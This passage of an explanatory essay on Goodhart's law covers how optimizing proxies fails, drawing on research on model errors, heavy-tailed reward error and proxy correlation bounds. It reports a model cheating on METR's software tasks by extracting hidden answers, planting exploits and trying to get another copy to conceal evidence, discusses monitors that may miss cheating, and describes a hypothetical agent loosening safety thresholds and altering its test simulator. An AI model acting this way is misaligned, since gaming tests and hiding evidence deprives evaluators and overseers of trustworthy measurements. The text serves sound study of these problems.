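Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the inconsistent share of errors fell on easy questions and rose, though noisily, on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both kinds of error fell as size increased, but bias fell faster.

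The inconsistent share of a model's error can rise even as the model behaves less erratically. In the coding experiment, each attempt passes or fails a given software test. If it passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the inconsistent share is p. When a model improves from passing a test 50 percent of the time to 90 percent, variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the inconsistent share rises from 50 to 90 percent. The multiple-choice experiments used a different measure of error, so this exact relationship does not apply to them.

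General competence tends to reduce inconsistent errors because they are bad for almost every purpose. A model that loses track of a calculation will do worse on both the proxy and the true value, just as a crooked die made both fewer and weaker nails. Averaging also reduces inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from the same model, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, but bias did not change.

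Suppose an answer is off by a fixed amount b plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average squared error after combining E answers is

b² + σ²/E.

With b = 1 and σ = 3, a single answer has an error of 10, of which 10 percent is systematic error from b. Combining 100 answers reduces the error to 1.09, of which 92 percent is systematic.

More capability can also remove a systematic error, such as a misconception that better training data corrects. It is less likely to help when the training goal differs from what the developer wants. If a developer rewards a coding model for passing a set of tests, better programming at first raises both the pass rate and the quality of the software. But a more skilled model might also find a way to read the expected answers, which a weaker one could not do. The systematic error then grows with capability, even though the model makes fewer slips.

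Hägele and colleagues discuss this possibility. They divide bias into two parts, a model's average departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people intended. If the goal is badly specified, they expect the second part to dominate as the other errors shrink. They can't test this with their experiments because they chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they believed the training goals were not meaningfully wrong.

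They still expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They conclude that research on badly specified goals, and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards, becomes relatively more important.

Critics think the results don't support such a broad conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense, and that the claim about larger models is technically true but misleading. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, sorting questions by reasoning length doesn't rule out other explanations. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

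The first objection seems right. If a model breaks a rule in one run out of five, always to get a higher score, then 80 percent of its error on that rule counts as inconsistent by the formula above, even though every violation serves the same goal. So measuring how often a model's results vary can't establish whether its failures have a common purpose.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of a cheat

More capable models tend to follow explicit instructions better. One of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests instruction following, and scores on it correlated positively with scores on each of the others. But a capable model may still break the rules of a task when doing so raises its score.

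METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

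METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

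| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The proxy is passing the tests, and counting all passes, including those from cheating, gives the highest estimate. The omitted good is solving the task within the rules. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But this may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

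METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The high cheating rate may therefore come partly from the test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model and shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

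A later model with much less visible misbehaviour could worry METR more. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of runs and monitors catch nine cases out of ten, so the detected rate is 9 percent. After further training, the detected rate falls to 1 percent. The model may now cheat in only about 1 percent of runs, or it may cheat as often as before and escape detection nine times out of ten. Evaluators who see only the detected rate can't tell which has happened, and METR thinks that ruling out the second possibility would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

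## What a correlation can and cannot predict near the optimum

Suppose a proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.5 among existing systems, and someone tries to pick the best of a million new ones by proxy score alone. The correlation mostly reflects ordinary systems, because there are so many of them. But the result of the search depends on the few systems with extreme scores, which hardly affect the correlation.

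### One correlation, three outcomes

If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting harder on the proxy always raises the expected true value. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected true value is the correlation times the proxy score. If the correlation is 0.5, a system 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected true value 2 standard deviations above average, and a system at 10 has an expected true value of 5.

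The same correlation can lead to a very different result. Let the true value be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the proxy be the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of √3. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. The table compares a normal error with one that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but produces huge errors much more often:

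| Minimum proxy score, in standard deviations | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the gain peaks a little past one standard deviation and then shrinks toward zero. A moderately high score usually comes from a good system, but an extremely high one nearly always comes from a huge error, because huge errors are far more common than huge true values. This problem doesn't show up under weak selection, where the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better because most of its errors are smaller.

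*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that the gain vanishes for a large class of errors. The error must be independent of the true value and subexponential, which roughly means that a very large sum of two such errors is nearly always due to just one of them. The error's tail must also be heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected systems grows without limit.

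If the error is independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy can't do worse on average than picking at random. For any given error, requiring a minimum proxy score means requiring a minimum true value, which can't lower the average. "Catastrophic" here means that selection does no better than picking at random.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its starting point. Suppose the reward overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A model could give its usual answers 99 percent of the time and one of these overrated answers 1 percent of the time. This would raise its average reward by at least about 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15, while 99 percent of its answers would be no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-in-a-billion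 error would be about 6 points, and the same mix of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.06 points.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some models can reach any reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. If the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the best models arbitrarily useful. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. But they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them.

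The third outcome comes from a boundary. In an example of Garrabrant's, points (U, V) come from a normal distribution in which U and V are correlated, only points inside a large circle are allowed, and the one with the highest U is chosen. With a correlation of 0.5, standard deviations of 1 and a circle of radius 4, V averages 1.0 where U is 2 and about 1.3 where U is 3. But V averages only 0.5 where U is 3.9, because the circle leaves little room for it, and V must be zero where U is 4.

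About one point in a thousand has a U above 3, and about one in a million has one above 3.9. Drawing more points therefore improves V at first but eventually makes it worse. The circle excludes only about one point in 700, so the correlation stays close to 0.5. Someone who studied a few hundred points might never notice the boundary. Maximizing x on the disc in the first section led to the same kind of endpoint.

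### Weak, strong and benign

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Among the systems with the highest proxy scores, the correlation between the proxy and the true value approaches zero in the weak form and turns negative in the strong one.

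For the weak form, suppose that the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The overall correlation is about 0.94. Once the minimum proxy score is above 1, the selected systems have an average true value of 0.90. Raising the minimum further does not change this average, because exponential errors above any given size exceed it by 0.1 on average.

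A power-law error behaves differently, because the larger it has to be, the further it tends to exceed the size required. A bad system needs a larger error than a good one to reach the minimum proxy score, so its score also tends to end up further above that minimum. Among the selected systems, higher proxy scores therefore go with lower true values. As the minimum rises, average true value first increases, then drops sharply and returns to its level without selection.

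If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's is thicker. In one calculation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the error the thicker tail but a standard deviation only 1/256 of the true value's, which gives a correlation above 0.99999. The strong form appeared only when they selected about one system in 4 million. Even an almost perfect correlation can't rule out a failure that far from ordinary systems, but most people would never select hard enough to encounter it.

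El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever he has already seen. The designer measures the user's satisfaction as if his tastes were ten times as resistant to change as they really are. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, this measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best version scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the version that scored best on the measure got only 986. They don't treat this simple model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows how the error in a measure can depend on what the algorithm does to its users.

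Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form and define the others by what happens to the true value:

| Form | Average true value under ever stronger selection | Correlation among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Approaches zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
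| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

If the proxy and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting strongly on the proxy still raises true value on average. A correlation of 0.5 across all systems falls to about 0.12 among those at least 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy, but these systems are still, on average, 2.1 standard deviations above the overall mean in true value. A weak correlation among the best systems is therefore not evidence that further selection is useless, just as it was not evidence of a trade-off among decathletes.

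The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the true value falls from its peak, while the later definition requires the true value to approach its minimum. With an independent power-law error, the true value falls only back to the average, so the effect is strong by the first definition and weak by the second.

### When the error depends on the true value

All but one of these examples with tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, but real errors often depend on it. An expert's judgement may be a good proxy for the quality of honest research plans, but a plan written to manipulate the expert can score very high for reasons unrelated to its quality. A search for the highest score will favour such plans.

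Making a proxy more accurate can reduce the gain from strong selection. Suppose true value is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy's correlation with true value is 0.45, and the average true value of the selected systems rises without limit as selection gets stronger. Removing the error for every system whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average, good or bad, raises the correlation to 0.52, but the average true value of the selected systems can then no longer exceed 1.

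The excellent systems now get accurate scores, which are lower than the scores of mediocre systems that got lucky. With a minimum score of 10, the true quality of the selected systems averaged about 2.1 with the original error and about 0.6 with the smaller error. So in this case light-tailed error was not enough to make selection safe, because the excellent systems also had to benefit from luck as often as the mediocre ones did.

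Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider errors that aren't independent of the true value. If the variables are jointly normal and the proxy is positively correlated with the true value, stronger selection on the proxy still raises the average true value. But they construct an example in which worse systems tend to have larger errors. The true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0. If the smallest error is 0.1 and errors above x occur with probability (0.1/x)³, the correlation between proxy and true value is above 0.99. Selecting the top one in 20,000 systems by proxy raises the average true value to about 10.7, but selecting the top one in 8 million lowers it to about 0.4, which is worse than picking at random.

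In this example, errors with thinner tails make the true value fall faster as the minimum score rises, the opposite of what one might expect from the results on independent error. So a developer can't use the tail of a proxy's error alone to judge whether the proxy is safe.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that true value can fall without limit even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. In their example, the errors have the thickest tails where the true value is lowest, so the highest scores increasingly come from the worst systems.

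In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from this kind of result that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, since the error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for avoiding it. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. These examples fit the claim about the breaking point well, at least for someone who knows only the correlation. The claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which establish what follows from each kind of error but not how common each kind is.

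### Four ways for the relationship to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | The highest scorer was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
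| Causal | Someone's own action changes the relationship | So many windmills stand in one place that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The heavy-tailed error in the first table is the regressional type, and Garrabrant's circle is the extremal type. Both can occur when someone only chooses among existing systems, whereas the causal type requires an intervention. For example, suppose scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, pupils may do better on both tests, but the scores will be less correlated afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the overall outcome need not be worse.

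If the teacher changes the scores instead, the proxy rises and learning stays the same. A correlation can't distinguish between these interventions, because it contains no information about how someone will raise the proxy.

### Slack doesn't protect the omitted good

Even when some change would improve every good, someone who maximizes the proxy may not choose it.

Suppose the manager of the nail factory can adjust machine speed and maintenance. One more unit of speed adds 1 to the count and subtracts 0.5 from strength. One more unit of maintenance adds 1 to strength and does not change the count. The gradient of a good is the direction in which it rises fastest, and a small step changes the good by the step's dot product with the gradient. In the order (speed, maintenance), the gradient of the count is (1, 0) and the gradient of strength is (−0.5, 1).

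The step (1, 1) raises the count by 1 and strength by 0.5, so the factory has slack. But a manager who follows the count's gradient takes the step (1, 0), which raises the count by 1 and lowers strength by 0.5. Strength therefore falls from the first step, even though the factory may be far from its frontier.

A small change can raise both the proxy and the omitted good unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the angle between the gradients is θ degrees, a share 1 − θ/180 of the directions that raise the proxy also raise the omitted good. Here the angle is about 117 degrees, so the share is about 35 percent. But the steepest path for the proxy harms the omitted good whenever the angle is more than 90 degrees, as it is here.

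Nail count and strength could still show a reassuring correlation across factories. Suppose that competent managers run their machines faster and also maintain them better. Let competence add the same amount, with a variance of 1, to both speed and maintenance, and let each also vary independently with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between count and strength is then +0.70. A manager who becomes more competent will improve both, but speeding up the machines alone will make the nails weaker.

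A manager who cares only about the number of nails chooses improvements partly by cost. If training a foreman improves both speed and maintenance, and is the cheapest way to make more nails, the manager will train the foreman and make the nails stronger by accident. Once he has made all the improvements of this kind, he may only increase speed, even if more expensive changes could still improve both the number of nails and their strength.

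### When every good uses the same budget

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all the attributes that people value draw on the same limited resources. Their first theorem is that if a robot maximizes a proxy that leaves out some of these attributes, and settles on a final state, each omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

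That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. For any given level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy toward its upper limit will then eventually bring utility below any level, however low.

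Take two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 10 and utility −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The robot maximizes x. Utility comes close to zero when both attributes are high, and it gets worse very quickly if either falls below zero:

| | x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with slack | 2 | 2 | −0.27 |
| Budget used up | 8 | 2 | −0.14 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| After more optimization | 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
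| After still more | 13 | −3 | −20.1 |

The theorem holds from any starting state, so slack doesn't prevent the eventual loss. An observer who watched only while there was slack could still see the proxy and utility rise together.

The theorem depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the content recommendation example from the first section, if none of the four attributes can go below zero, maximizing the sum of the first two gives them about 7.1 each, for a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20. As on the disc, only systems that start with high utility lose. A system that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) loses about 4 points, while one that starts with 2 of each gains about 6.

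The other crucial assumption is that increasing any attribute uses resources. On the tilted oval in the first section, the highest count required fairly strong nails, so the argument for the first theorem fails there. An omitted good is safest when the proxy can't reach its maximum without that good.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) connects the theorem to an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimizing the world for a slightly altered version of human values would leave it without value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalize this argument for the case where the altered version omits part of human values.

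A proxy can also fail when it includes everything valuable but gets the weights slightly wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth M points, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state worth almost nothing. The proxy also gives M/20 points for each step in an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to the goal. If each trip to the goal takes 100 steps, say, going there repeatedly earns M/100 per step. The agent therefore scores higher on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the goal, even though the proxy gives the goal 20 times as many points as a step in that state.

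Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to make an incomplete proxy safe in their model. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult because someone must enforce the constraint for attributes that nobody has listed.

Another option is to change the proxy as the robot works. At each stage, the proxy should contain the attributes that add the most utility per unit of budget. In the content example, at (2, 2, 6, 6), lowering an attribute at 6 slightly frees enough budget to raise one at 2 by about three times as much, so a proxy made of the first two attributes improves utility at first. People must update the proxy before the robot has moved too far, and the robot must not waste resources. If it did waste them, it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice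 would be to switch it off at once.

### A guarantee based on the correlation

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a positive correlation in a reference population is limited evidence about a proxy, and argues that people should test a proxy under the pressure it will face in use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how much the correlation can guarantee if the optimized policy stays close enough to a reference policy.

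Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true value under the reference policy. Call the gain in true value ΔV and the gain in the proxy ΔP, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

ΔV ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared distance, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one. χ² is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the old policy.

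The bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts, r times the true value and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true value. When a policy moves by χ², the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 changes by at most √χ². The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the gain in the proxy, and the rest must come from the true value. The bound holds without any assumption about tails or independence.

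Suppose that r = 0.9, the proxy is normally distributed, and the new policy keeps only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores. Keeping a share a of them gives χ² = 1/a − 1:

| Share kept | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true value | Gain if both are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| A fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| A twentieth | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
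| A hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | None | 2.40 |

The guarantee holds only down to about the top 4 percent. If we keep a smaller share, true value may well keep rising, but the correlation can no longer rule out a loss. Keeping only the top-scoring outcomes guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above about 0.6. With a correlation of 0.5, it guarantees nothing, whatever share we keep, but making high-scoring outcomes somewhat more likely can still guarantee a small gain.

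Unlike KL divergence, χ² grows quickly when a policy makes rare outcomes much more likely. The model that gave a one-in-a-billion answer 1 percent of the time had a KL divergence of about 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000. The bound rules out any guarantee for such a model.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both distances in simulations. In one, self-driving cars were supposed to reduce commuting times, and the proxy was the average speed of traffic. Under ordinary driving, speed and commuting times were clearly correlated. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

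Four of their results show true reward, where higher is better. The penalized policies use χ² on the frequencies of situations and actions, or on answers for the language model:

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

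The penalty turned large losses into gains in every case. However, these results are for the best-performing penalty strength, and choosing it required knowing the true reward. Someone with only the proxy could set the strength from r, as the theorem suggests, but would first need enough judgements of true value to estimate r.

What the penalty compares also matters. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time changed the actions only a little but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone generally can't provide a guarantee like theirs. But their own method can only make use of things the reference policy already does occasionally. If that policy never solves a problem, there is no evidence about whether the proxy would reward a good solution.

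### How limited capability can help

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while an agent that acts at random is mostly harmless. In one imagined case, a coding agent manages an energy grid and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code. A less capable agent would struggle even to get its changes accepted.

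A theorem called "Goldilocks' Law" shows that, however little information about what people want is available, some proxy carrying that much information will, if optimized by the right limited amount, do better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem requires that some of these uninformed policies be better than others, so that even a little information can help in choosing between them. It doesn't show that a developer's proxy is one of the useful ones, or how hard to optimize it.

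Their case against unlimited optimization rests on a lower bound for the information that a safe proxy must contain. The bound is the product of two factors, one that grows as good outcomes become rarer and one that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to attain. Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated goal gives a value close to zero (0.01 in their formula). The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If an agent could attain any given outcome with probability at most one in a million, the proxy would need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

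Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be too large to meet, because describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones proved unattainable.

The theorem behind this argument assumes another kind of independence, in which knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. People and reward models do generalize. Someone who knows that one blackout is bad, for example, doesn't need to be told about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, so it remains open how much information a real proxy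 would need.
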